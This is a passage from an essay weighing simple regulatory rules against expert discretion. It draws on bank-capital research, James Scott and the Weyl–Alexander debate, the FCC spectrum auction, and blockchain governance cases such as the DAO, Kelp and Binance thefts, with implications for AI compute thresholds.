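Aikman and colleagues used corporate defaults from 1920 to 2011 to simulate 100 histories, each 100,000 years long, and calculated how much capital three methods would have required for a typical portfolio of business loans. The formula in the 2004 rules should leave a bank short of capital once in a thousand years. When its estimates used five years of data, it left the bank short ten times as often, because the required capital fell during calm periods as the last crisis dropped out of the data. The two simpler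 methods never left the bank short.

The simpler methods also required about 50% more capital than the model, which would make almost any rule look safer. The researchers therefore scaled down the weights in one of them until it required the same capital on average as the model, and it still did better. The model improved with more data, but needed roughly 20 years of data to reach its intended failure rate. It also did much better once the researchers set a simple minimum for its estimates. For the riskiest loans, the model did better than the simpler methods, with shortfalls in 6% of years compared with 30% under the 1988 rules, although it required two to three times as much capital.

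Haldane and Madouros found the opposite ranking when they tested the two ratios on 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure among these banks, but the leverage ratio was not a statistically significant predictor. They offered two explanations. American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect. Or detailed rules may work better for small banks, whose risks are easier to measure.

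To help decide between these, they tried to predict the same failures with a model that combined five common indicators of a bank's health. They fitted the model to random samples of the banks and tested it on others. When fitted to 100 banks, the model did worse than assuming every bank had the same chance of failing. Even when fitted to 1,000, it did worse than a single measure of how much cash and easily sold assets each bank had. More detail could therefore make predictions worse even for simple banks, but this does not explain why the risk-weighted ratio did better than the leverage ratio.

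Yang looked at size directly, using 417 failures among American commercial banks between 2008 and 2012. She estimated each bank's chance of failure from its leverage and risk-weighted ratios a year earlier, allowing for its profits, bad loans, funding and local economy. Across all the banks, both ratios predicted failure well. She then split the banks into the largest 10% and the rest. Among the larger banks, adding the leverage ratio to a model that already had the risk-weighted ratio significantly improved the predictions, but adding the risk-weighted ratio to a model that already had the leverage ratio did not. Among the smaller banks, the reverse was true.

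Yang's explanation is that large banks have more complicated business and more scope to manipulate their risk weights. However, the leverage ratio model identified only slightly more failures. The large-bank failures she studied also included hardly any of the 100 largest banks, because the government rescued those banks and she did not count rescues as failures. She concluded that the risk-weighted ratio should remain the main requirement, with the leverage ratio in support. Haldane and Madouros had argued that for the largest banks the order should, if anything, be the reverse.

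### One measure or several

A simple rule can also use more than one number. *The more the merrier?*, a 2021 Bank of England staff paper by Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, tested the two capital ratios and the net stable funding ratio on 76 large banks. The funding ratio compares a bank's reliable funding, such as deposits, with its longer-term commitments. The combined rule flagged a bank if it fell below the threshold for any of the three measures. For each hit rate from 5% to 95%, the researchers searched for the thresholds that gave the fewest false alarms.

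The leverage ratio was the best single predictor. At hit rates below 80% it did as well as all three measures together. Above that the combination did best, and Buckmann and colleagues argue that high hit rates matter most, since the failure of a large bank costs society far more than an unnecessary investigation. The combination also allowed a lower threshold on each measure. These are the thresholds for catching 85% of the failures:

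| Measure | Threshold when used alone | Threshold in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

On the data used to choose the thresholds, three measures were bound to do at least as well as one, because the researchers could set two of the thresholds so low that they never flagged a bank. Their tests on other data therefore matter more, and after these they still favoured a small set of measures. Three thresholds are a very simple rule compared with millions of calculations. The result supports using few measures more than it supports using only one.

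Aikman and colleagues built one such rule by arranging four measures as a series of yes-or-no questions, beginning with the leverage ratio. UBS, a Swiss bank that later needed government support, had a leverage ratio of 1.7%, so the first question flagged it on its own. Its other figures looked healthy, and a method that averaged them all might have given a weaker warning. But the American bank Wachovia passed, with a leverage ratio of 5.6%. Part of its trouble was an especially large exposure to subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covered.

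### Whether the leverage ratio predicted well because few countries limited it

Before the crisis, most regulators limited the risk-weighted ratio and not the leverage ratio. De Gregorio thought this was the main reason the leverage ratio predicted failure better. Banks arrange their business to satisfy whatever limit applies, so the regulated measure becomes less informative, as Goodhart's law suggests. He argued that the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor if regulators had limited the leverage ratio instead.

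The 1988 and 2004 Basel agreements had no leverage limit, but the United States and Canada kept their own. According to a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2014), these limits did not cover every commitment outside a bank's balance sheet. When Buckmann and colleagues separated the regions, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio in North America, and worse in the rest of the world. They wrote that this pattern is consistent with Goodhart's law, but that banks in the two regions may also have faced different risks. In both regions, the two ratios together predicted failure better than either alone.

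Yang's results make the explanation less certain. All the banks she studied were American and had to meet a leverage limit, yet the leverage ratio was the better predictor among the larger ones. Aikman and colleagues found that it did relatively poorly among large American banks. The results might differ because Aikman and colleagues counted many rescued banks as failures and Yang did not.

Even if the limit made the leverage ratio a worse predictor of bank failure, it may still have done some good. Banks might have kept their ratio above the minimum while taking more risk elsewhere, in which case the limit achieved less than regulators hoped. But weak banks might also have raised more capital to comply. Banks would then have had similar ratios, and the ratio would have predicted failure less well. In the same way, if every driver obeyed the speed limit, speed would be a poor predictor of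 accidents, but the limit would still prevent some. The studies measure how well each ratio predicted failure, so they can't show how many failures a limit prevented.

### Simple rules and supervisors

American regulators have recently begun to rely less on the leverage ratio. In late 2025 they relaxed the version that applies to the largest banks, effective April 2026. OCC (2025), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, warns that a leverage limit can discourage banks from safe activities when it is the strictest rule they face, because it treats a US government bond like a riskier corporate bond. The regulators want the leverage ratio to serve as a backstop to the risk-weighted requirement. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025), the leverage requirement for all these banks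 is now lower than the risk-weighted one.

Haldane and Madouros wanted a shorter rulebook partly so that supervisors could use more judgement, and they proposed having fewer but more experienced supervisors. They thought supervisors before the crisis spent so much time checking small, rule-based risks that they may have missed the ones that could destroy a bank. De Gregorio also thought regulators needed discretion, because limits on two ratios would leave weaknesses elsewhere.

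Later evidence on supervisors is mixed. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found that supervisors anticipated most bank failures with high accuracy, and that stricter supervision during the financial crisis made banks acknowledge more of their losses. Tarullo (2026) attributes the crisis mainly to inadequate, outdated rules and the banks' own poor risk management, and partly to failures of supervision. Haldane and Madouros worried most that few supervisors will ever have worked through a systemic crisis, since one may come only once or twice a century.

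## The case against, and the proposal to combine rules with judgement

The best-known criticism of government by simplification is James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott, a political scientist at Yale, begins with early modern governments, whose officials often didn't know who owned a field or how much it yielded. To collect taxes and raise armies, these governments introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and maps of land ownership. Scott calls this making a society legible. He compares the results to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. A government can also use such a map to change what it depicts. Once the law recognises only the owner on the map, neighbours who used to share the land may lose their rights to it.

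Local people rarely need this kind of simplification. Scott points out in a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), that customary names identify people and places precisely enough for anyone who lives there. Governments standardise names to help an official "stranger" who has to work in many places. A regulator comparing AI companies is in much the same position, which is one reason to count operations.

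### Scientific forestry

Scott opens with forestry in Prussia and Saxony, where officials in the late eighteenth century feared a shortage of wood. Foresters had been dividing each forest into equal plots and cutting one a year, but their maps were poor and the most valuable trees grew unevenly, so they couldn't predict the revenue. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann devised a better method, in which assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so they could count the trees of each size from the nails left over. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used tables of these figures to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

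The tables were only a way of measuring forests, but foresters then changed the forests to fit them. They cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed, mostly broadleaved woodland with Norway spruce or Scotch pine, planted at the same time in straight rows. An inexperienced crew could look after such a forest by following a few standard rules. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great commercial success and reversed the decline in the wood supply. But peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines the old forest had provided.

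Wood production fell only with the second crop, about a century after the change. A forester whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently benefited from soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had removed the dead wood and undergrowth that would have renewed it. Insects that specialised in spruce multiplied, and storms could flatten trees of the same age all at once. Foresters put up nesting boxes for birds and brought in ant colonies, but they kept planting a single species.

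The case is good evidence that a simplification can leave out something vital without anyone noticing for decades, but weaker evidence that the foresters chose badly. The loss of 20 to 30% is relative to an exceptionally good first crop, so the second may still have produced more wood than the degraded forest the foresters had replaced. Scott also uses *Waldsterben* (forest death) for the worst cases, which could confuse readers who remember the German alarm of the 1980s. According to the FAO, the UN's agriculture agency, people at the time blamed the damage mainly on air pollution. *Beschädigte Vegetation und sterbender Wald* (Bemmann 2012) also connects the term with pollution.

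The foresters' two omissions called for different remedies. Peasants knew at once what they had lost, and the foresters could have found out by asking them. Nobody understood what was happening to the soil, so asking people would probably not have revealed the problem, but keeping some mixed forest for comparison might have.

### Four conditions for disaster

Scott doesn't think simplification is enough to cause a catastrophe on the scale of Soviet collectivisation or the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers. He lists four conditions, all of them necessary:

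1. Officials simplify nature or society in order to administer it.
2. Planners have an uncritical faith in science and rational design, which he calls high modernism.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to impose the plan by force.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist.

Scott writes that such simplifications are by themselves "the unremarkable tools of modern statecraft", and that governments need them to provide welfare as much as to round people up. The blog post *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) also interprets Scott as opposing authoritarian planning rather than science. A democracy that adopts a compute threshold meets Scott's first condition and perhaps his second, but the companies it regulates are well able to resist.

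Scott argues that the plans failed because they ignored or suppressed practical knowledge, which he calls by the Greek word *mētis*, and that any scheme that does the same will fail. Factories also depend on this knowledge. Workers can nearly halt production by following every rule to the letter, because the work relies on habits and improvisation that nobody has written down.

How strongly this counts against a simple rule depends on how much the rule tries to control. A speed limit fixes one number and lets drivers choose their routes, whereas the foresters' plan fixed the species, the spacing and the date of planting. The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing Scott's book, noted that it closely resembled the work of the Austrian economists, who also argued that planners can't gather everything people know locally. Friedrich Hayek, the best known of them, concluded that governments should keep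 to general rules and leave the rest to markets. Scott rejects Hayek's faith in markets because he thinks large companies standardise the world as thoroughly as states do. Even so, his argument is compatible with a rule that limits one thing and lets people arrange the rest.

### Weyl's case against technocracy

Glen Weyl made his name in mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises auctions, voting systems and similar rules. A year after he and Buterin compared central planning to overfitting, he turned Scott's argument on his own profession. Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, defines technocracy as leaving most policy to experts in formal methods, while the public judges only the final outcomes. He argues in six steps:

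1. Every formal system has blind spots that its designers can't anticipate, partly because they come from a narrow section of society.
2. If outsiders can object only to outcomes, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the system.
3. These failures lead people to distrust experts even where the science is sound.
4. When experts explain a design simply, people outside the profession can criticise it, adapt it and put it to use.
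5. Experts should therefore treat explanation as part of the design, and design as part of a public debate.
6. Experts who see no need to explain themselves tend to take too much power and neglect the work they could do well.

The argument depends on outsiders having information that designers need and can't get through votes, prices or clicks. Weyl's best evidence for this is that experts write papers and argue in seminars to communicate with each other, which suggests they know how little a vote or a price conveys.

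Weyl asks designers to balance three aims. Optimality is how well a design performs according to the model, fidelity is how closely the model matches the world, and legibility is how easily outsiders can understand the design. Greater fidelity usually makes a design more complicated and so less legible. Weyl would give up some performance to keep a design understandable, and he prefers property websites with posted prices to the elaborate auctions in which governments sell radio frequencies.

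This is also an argument for simple rules, and it leads to much the same advice as Buterin's. Weyl's complaint applies at least as much to expert discretion, if the experts can't explain their decisions. But a rule can be easy to state and still hard to criticise. Most people can understand that a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but very few could say whether that is the right threshold.

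Weyl extended the argument to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He doubted that any small group could specify those goals completely, so he put more weight on making AI systems understandable and on institutions that prevent any person or machine from gaining disproportionate power. *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community* objected that alignment researchers were already trying to make AI systems understandable.

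### Alexander's reply and Weyl's answer

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that critics of technocracy always return to the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília and Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York. He listed other policies that experts imposed against strong opposition, including compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation and the American interstate highways. Rallies against smallpox vaccination in nineteenth-century England drew tens of thousands of people.

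Alexander added that Weyl's examples don't fit Weyl's definition. Moses had no formal training in planning, and Oscar Niemeyer, the architect of Brasília, didn't build a trial village and measure how it performed. Alexander also noticed that Scott and Weyl mean opposite things by legibility. Scott worries about officials making the public legible to themselves, while Weyl wants experts to make their plans legible to the public.

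Alexander thinks the word "technocracy" lumps together several separate disputes, including whether planners should intervene at all, whether experts or the public should decide, and whether a fixed mechanism or human judgement should settle each case. He defends mechanisms because they constrain people. American politicians who use their judgement to draw electoral districts often draw strange shapes that favour their own party. Someone who writes a short program to divide a state into compact polygons has much less room to cheat, and anyone can inspect the program. He also writes that American colleges in the 1920s replaced admission by exam results with an overall assessment of each applicant because they wanted to admit fewer Jews.

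In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew too little about the rationalists, the online movement he had criticised and Alexander had defended. He said he objected only to experts who adopt mechanisms without explaining them to people who think differently, not to the mechanisms themselves. He rejected two of Alexander's examples. He would not call desegregation a technocratic invention, because communities had campaigned for it for decades. He thought Taiwan had handled the coronavirus best, with help from a minister, Audrey Tang, who had deliberately rejected the rationalists' approach. He also pointed out that his essay had included recent failures, among them the American spectrum auction.

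Neither writer took examples from a representative sample of policies, so their exchange can't show how often expert schemes fail. Desegregation is a poor example for either writer, since activists demanded it and judges then imposed it on towns that resisted. Alexander's point about room to cheat is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how many schemes succeeded.

### The spectrum auction

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, bought radio frequencies from television stations for $10.1 billion and sold them to mobile phone companies for $19.6 billion. It bought them through a descending auction, in which it offered a high price and lowered it until only as many sellers remained as it needed. The best strategy for an owner with one station was to stay in until the price fell to what the station was worth, but an owner with several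 could sometimes do better by holding one back.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the FCC must buy two of four interchangeable stations, worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $50 million to their owners. It lowers the price it offers for each station until only two remain. The $50 million station drops out first, then the $30 million one, so the price stops at $30 million and the FCC pays $60 million for the other two. If one firm owns both, it gains $30 million. But if the firm keeps its $20 million station out of the auction, the price stops at $50 million, when the most valuable station drops out. The firm then gains $40 million on its $10 million station, and the FCC pays $100 million in total. The owner of the $30 million station also gains $20 million without doing anything unusual.

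Three private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* reports that they gave up 19 in the FCC's auction and sold another 26 soon afterwards, generally at a loss, as one would expect if they had held stations back to raise prices. In *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that such bidding by all owners of several stations raised total payments by 13.5% for the amount of spectrum the FCC finally bought, and by 42.4% for the larger amount it first sought. The researchers still called the auction "a triumph of modern market design".

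Weyl (2020) called it a failure. He wrote that early drafts of the rules had included a safeguard, but the final version did little or nothing to limit these profits, and that two years of secrecy over the bids made it hard to find out what went wrong. In *The Market Design Community and the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, Paul Milgrom (2020), the economist who led the auction's design, answered that the law required the secrecy. His team had proposed the safeguard, a form of price cap, and dropped it under pressure from the private equity firms and others. A second measure, which offered less to stations that reached fewer people, stayed in the rules despite their opposition. He estimated that the private equity firms gained about $100 million from manipulation, compared with tens of billions of dollars in public benefit.

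That comparison leaves out what other owners gained. If the simulated 13.5% applied to the actual payments, the extra cost would be about $1.2 billion. That is still small compared with the benefits Milgrom claims, and most of it would be money moved from taxpayers to station owners. Milgrom says the manipulation did not affect how much spectrum was transferred, while Microeconomic Insights says it may have reduced the amount.

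Weyl is right that the design relied on a false assumption, since many owners had more than one station. Newspapers had been reporting the firms' purchases for years before the auction, so people outside the profession knew this too. But if Milgrom's account is correct, the designers also knew, and lobbying defeated their remedy. Explaining a flaw to the public helps only if someone has the power to fix it. The auction also isn't evidence against simple rules, because it was extremely complicated. The FCC had to find new channels for the remaining stations without causing interference, a task Milgrom compares to a sudoku with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Doraszelski and colleagues suggest a fairly simple correction, which is to bar owners from withdrawing only the stations that were unlikely to earn much. They estimate that this would have removed 71 to 89% of the extra payments.

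### How many approvals a policy needs

A policy can also fail because too many people have to act on it. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky studied a federal project to create jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The government would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and the companies that used them would hire local people. As *The EDA in Oakland* recounts, the project had funding, local leaders seemed willing and there was little conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened.

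Pressman and Wildavsky explained this by counting approvals. If a project needs n independent approvals, each with probability p, the chance of getting them all is pⁿ. With thirty approvals at 95% each, the chance is about 21%.

| Chance of each approval | 5 approvals | 10 approvals | 30 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If supporters can try once more after each refusal, with the same odds, each approval has a 99.75% chance and the whole project about 93%. If all thirty officials follow the same leader and so approve or refuse together, the project's chance is 95%. Ernest Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case. The model is best read as a warning that small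 risks add up.

The warning is a reason to prefer rules with fewer steps, which often means a simple universal rule rather than one with many exceptions. However, even a one-line rule such as a compute threshold may take many steps to carry out. Some technologists have taken the warning seriously. According to *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*, Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, named *Implementation* as her favourite book.

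### A rule to select and a body to judge

A third position is that a simple rule should select the cases that deserve attention, and an accountable body should then decide each one on its facts. The American guideline on hiring works roughly like this, as does Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as an initial filter. Haldane similarly called for more judgement in bank supervision.

The rule makes the first stage easy and predictable, and the body can consider what the rule leaves out. To be accountable, the body has to publish its reasons, allow appeals and let outsiders check its record. *Response to Glen Weyl on Technocracy and the Rationalist Community* doubts that the general public can do this, and asks how ordinary people could have fixed the spectrum auction. It quotes a proposal for a small group of trusted auditors to examine an organisation closely, in a way that a wider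 audience can follow.

Adding a body of this kind does not reduce every kind of error. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a threshold covers 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Reviewers restrict 80% of the dangerous models they see and, by mistake, 20% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would cover 98% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models restricted | Harmless models restricted |
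|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | 90% | 10% |
| Same threshold, then review | 72% | 2% |
| Lower threshold, then review | 78% | 6% |

Adding review to the rule spares most of the harmless models but lets more dangerous ones through. Lowering the threshold makes up for part of this loss, but as long as reviewers miss a fifth of the dangerous models they see, no threshold can raise the share caught above 80%. The combination works well only if the reviewers are good. It also helps if they can examine models below the threshold, because otherwise they cannot catch the dangerous ones that the rule misses.

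Scott Alexander cites a medical result that counts against combining rules with judgement. A formula for diagnosing psychosis beat doctors' judgement, and doctors who used the formula as an aid usually did worse than the formula alone. He wasn't sure that this applies to larger social decisions. Researchers could test the medical formula because they later learned the patients' diagnoses. No comparable record exists for dangerous AI models, so regulators have no proven formula that reviewers' judgement could make worse. But reviewers also haven't been able to practise on cases with known outcomes.

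Discretion also brings back the risk of favouritism that the simple rule was meant to prevent. Companies that can't change the threshold will lobby the reviewers instead. Lawmakers also have to specify what happens if the reviewers miss a deadline.

The choice between a simple rule, expert judgement and a combination turns largely on five questions:

1. Does automation remove discretion? A program can act without an official, but someone writes it and someone may be able to change it.
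2. Does universality remove administration? Officials who pay everyone don't need to test incomes, but they still have to find people and get the money to them.
3. Can a fixed number keep up? A threshold gives companies certainty for only as long as it still separates the cases that matter from the rest.
4. Does a measure survive as a limit? Companies may respond to a limit by changing what they report or how they work, without reducing the risk.
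5. Does judgement do better? Reviewers can consider facts that no rule mentions, but they need access, skill and independence to use them well.

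## Does automatic execution remove human discretion? The record of smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. It might hold a buyer's payment and release it to the seller on an agreed date, without a bank or lawyer approving the transfer. Ethereum has run such programs since 2015, often with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, so there is a long record of what people do when a program produces a result they dislike.

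### What "code is law" means

Some blockchain enthusiasts believe that "code is law", meaning that whatever a program permits is allowed. On this view, if a contract pays someone more than its authors intended, the recipient has done nothing wrong, because the program is the whole agreement.

The phrase "code is law" comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates what people do, much as statutes, social norms and prices do. For example, the internet provider AOL let no more than 23 people into a chat room at once. That limit stopped subscribers from gathering in a crowd as effectively as a ban would have, though no legislature had voted for it. Lessig concluded that the public should pay more attention to who writes such code and which values they build into it. Smart contract advocates later used the phrase to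 mean nearly the opposite, that people should accept the code's results once it is running.

### The DAO

The first big test of the doctrine was an investment fund called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", which launched on Ethereum in April 2016. Investors sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens, which they used to vote on which projects to fund. They put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. Under the fund's published terms, its code was the agreement and no other document could add to it. Even so, a small group of "curators" decided which proposals the investors could vote on.

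Investors who wanted to leave could ask the contract for their share. The contract sent the ether before updating its record of what it owed. On Ethereum, a payment to another program gives that program a chance to run, and in June 2016 someone exploited this with a program that answered each payment by requesting the same share again. The contract's records still showed the share as unpaid, so it paid each time. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), this was about a third of the fund's capital and worth $50–60 million.

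An anonymous open letter, supposedly from the attacker, called the withdrawals a legitimate use of the contract, which they were if code is law. But the fund's own rules kept the ether locked in a new account for several weeks, which gave everyone time to argue. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% of the vote favoured reversing the theft, although the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. In July, developers released software that altered the ledger so that investors could get their money back. Nobody had to run it, but most people did. A minority refused and carried on with the original ledger, now known as Ethereum Classic. As Travers Smith point out, the altered chain kept the name Ethereum, and the original never attracted the same following.

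### The Parity freeze

In November 2017 a user took control of code that hundreds of digital wallets written by the company Parity depended on, and then deleted it, apparently by accident. The owners of about 514,000 ether, worth some $150 million, could no longer move it, although nobody had stolen anything.

Restoring the deleted code would have been technically simple, and in April 2018 a Parity developer formally proposed it. In a poll of ether holders, 55% of the vote was against the proposal and 39% was in favour. Ethereum's developers never adopted it.

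There were sensible reasons to treat the cases differently. The DAO attacker had taken more than 4% of all ether when the network was less than a year old, whereas the Parity accident locked up about half a percent. By 2018 many users also feared that a second rescue would lead to endless requests for more. Favouritism is a less convincing explanation, because one of Parity's founders had also co-founded Ethereum. But no written rule stated when the community would alter the ledger. People weighed size, timing and precedent, as a court applying a standard would, but they had no duty to give reasons or to treat the next case the same way.

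### The Kelp exploit

Rewriting Ethereum's ledger takes the cooperation of thousands of people, but newer networks have made intervention much easier. Arbitrum, a "layer-2" network, processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. If nine of the twelve members of its Security Council agree, they can change the network's core programs immediately, without a public vote. Holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, elect the members, and those with more tokens get more votes.

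On 18 April 2026 attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service whose token, rsETH, represents ether that customers have locked up to earn a return. According to Travers Smith, the attackers exploited a bridge that Kelp relied on, a program that lets people move tokens between blockchains. The bridge's operators had set it to accept a message from another chain once a single verifier had confirmed it, and the attackers got a fake message confirmed. This gave them 116,500 rsETH with no ether behind it, which they used as security to borrow about $236 million of ether from lending programs. The weak point was a setting that people had chosen, and requiring a second verifier would have removed the single point of failure.

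Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum. Moving ether out of an account normally requires the account's private key, a secret number that works like a signature. On 21 April the council moved the ether without the attackers' key. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), in a single transaction the council replaced the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could impersonate any sender, used that version to transfer the ether to a frozen address, and restored the original program. One council member described "countless hours" of technical, ethical and political debate beforehand, and law enforcement also gave advice.

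Other companies and projects set up a relief fund, DeFi United, although no program required anyone to create it or contribute to it. The fund had secured over $300 million by the end of April. The lending service Aave's DAO and another project, Mantle, together contributed about 55,000 ether, and Aave's founder gave personally.

Token holders had to vote to release the frozen ether. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 90.96% of the votes were for sending it to the relief fund, and nearly all the rest were abstentions. On 1 May, the lawyer Charlie Gerstein and his colleagues had already served the DAO with a legal notice that forbade it to move the ether. His clients hold unpaid American court judgments against North Korea, totalling about $877 million before interest. They argued that because investigators had blamed a North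 Korean hacking group for the theft, the ether was North Korean property and they could collect it. The Defiant reports that a judge later allowed the transfer to Aave but did not decide who would finally keep the money.

The notice shows that the rescue unexpectedly gave Gerstein's clients someone they could usefully serve with legal papers. They had nobody to serve while the ether was in the thieves' account, but the council then moved it to an address that token holders controlled.

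### The Binance theft

The council used the same power again six months later, after hackers took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The theft makes a useful comparison because different people could stop different parts of the money. The figures come from Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) and Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026).

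| Stolen asset | Who could freeze it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| USDT, a dollar token | Tether, its issuer | Froze $971 million within 37 minutes of the main theft |
| USDC, a dollar token | Circle, its issuer | Froze $823 million three minutes later |
| Ether and ARB on Arbitrum | Arbitrum's Security Council | Moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB the next day |
| Other ether and bitcoin | Nobody | Attackers still held about $2.4 billion |

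Discretion clearly helped Binance, and its absence was expensive. In the last row, the rule that only the key-holder can move an asset worked as designed and protected the thieves.

Returning the money has again taken longer than freezing it. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December, two days before voting was due to close, 160.6 million votes supported sending the funds to Binance, above the 150 million needed. A delay of at least 18 days would follow the vote. Under the proposal, the transfer also depends on agreements to cover the council members' costs if someone sues them. Meanwhile, a court in Abu Dhabi approved a six-week deadline for holders of the stolen assets to surrender them. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

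### What courts have decided

No court appears to have accepted "code is law" as a general defence. The case that came closest to supporting it concerned Mango Markets, a trading and lending service. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg bought large amounts of Mango's token, which drove up its price, then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. He publicly called this a legal use of the program as designed. He later returned about $67 million in a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

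A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement. Mango had no terms of use that forbade manipulation, and clicking a button marked "borrow" did not amount to a promise to repay. Prosecutors could still appeal and bring the commodities charges again elsewhere.

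This is narrower than a ruling that anything the program permits is lawful. A service could change the outcome of a similar fraud case by publishing terms that forbid manipulation. Travers Smith note that Aave and others now have terms of use specifying which country's law applies. A September 2026 trial concerned $53 million taken from the exchange Uranium Finance through software bugs. The defence did not need the doctrine, because it argued that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*.

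Courts have paid more attention to who controls a program. After a $320 million theft in 2022 from Wormhole, another bridge, some of the money went into accounts on a service called Oasis. The company behind Oasis knew of a flaw in its software that would let it recover the money, and in 2023 the English High Court ordered the company to do so. In *Tulip Trading*, the Court of Appeal in London considered whether Bitcoin's developers might owe duties to people who had lost access to their coins. It held only that the question was serious enough for a trial, and that the answer would depend largely on how much control the developers actually had.

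The US Treasury had imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the service's unchangeable contracts, because nobody could own or control them and so they were not property. Removing every administrator can therefore put a program partly beyond the reach of the government as well as the people who wrote it.

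### How many contracts someone can change

A smart contract's code is fixed once it is on the blockchain. The standard workaround is to hold the assets in one contract, called a proxy, that runs code stored in a second contract. Whoever can point the proxy to a different contract can change what happens to the assets.

Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022), in *Not so immutable*, found 8,225 distinct contracts of this kind on Ethereum that someone could upgrade. About half were each controlled by a single account, and another 14% or so by wallets that require several people's signatures, as Arbitrum's council does. An earlier study, *In Code We Trust?* by Fröwis and Böhme (2017), used a broader test and found that two in five contracts on Ethereum required users to trust at least one outside party.

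Both studies count contracts, and most contracts hold very little money, so the figures don't show how much depends on an administrator. They do show that a council of twelve publicly named members is a fairly strong safeguard by the standards of the field. A user of a contract controlled by a single account has to trust one person, often anonymous, who can change the rules overnight.

There are good reasons for keeping such powers, since programmers make mistakes that nobody can fix without an administrator. But thieves can also obtain an administrator's power. Less than three weeks before the Kelp theft, attackers took about $285 million from Drift, a trading service with its own Security Council. They posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors in person at conferences and deposited over $1 million to win their trust. They then obtained signatures from the council that worked like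 a blank cheque. Drift had no waiting period during which someone might have noticed, so the attackers could immediately make it accept a worthless token as security and remove the limits on withdrawals. They took about half of everything it held in twelve minutes.

### A rule that held

Uniswap, an exchange that opened on Ethereum in 2018, is the best counterexample. Most exchanges need people to offer prices, but Uniswap uses a formula. Depositors put two assets into a pool. Anyone may take out some of one asset if they pay in enough of the other to keep the product of the two reserves constant:

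x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and $200,000, so that k is 20 million and the starting price is $2,000 per ether. Someone who buys 10 ether leaves 90 in the pool. The dollars must then rise to 20,000,000 ÷ 90, or about $222,222, so the buyer pays about $22,222. Uniswap's standard fee of 0.3% brings this to about $22,289. Larger purchases quickly become more expensive:

| Ether bought | Cost before fees | Average price per ether |
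|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,020 | $2,020 |
| 10 | $22,222 | $2,222 |
| 50 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| 90 | $1,800,000 | $20,000 |
| 99 | $19,800,000 | $200,000 |

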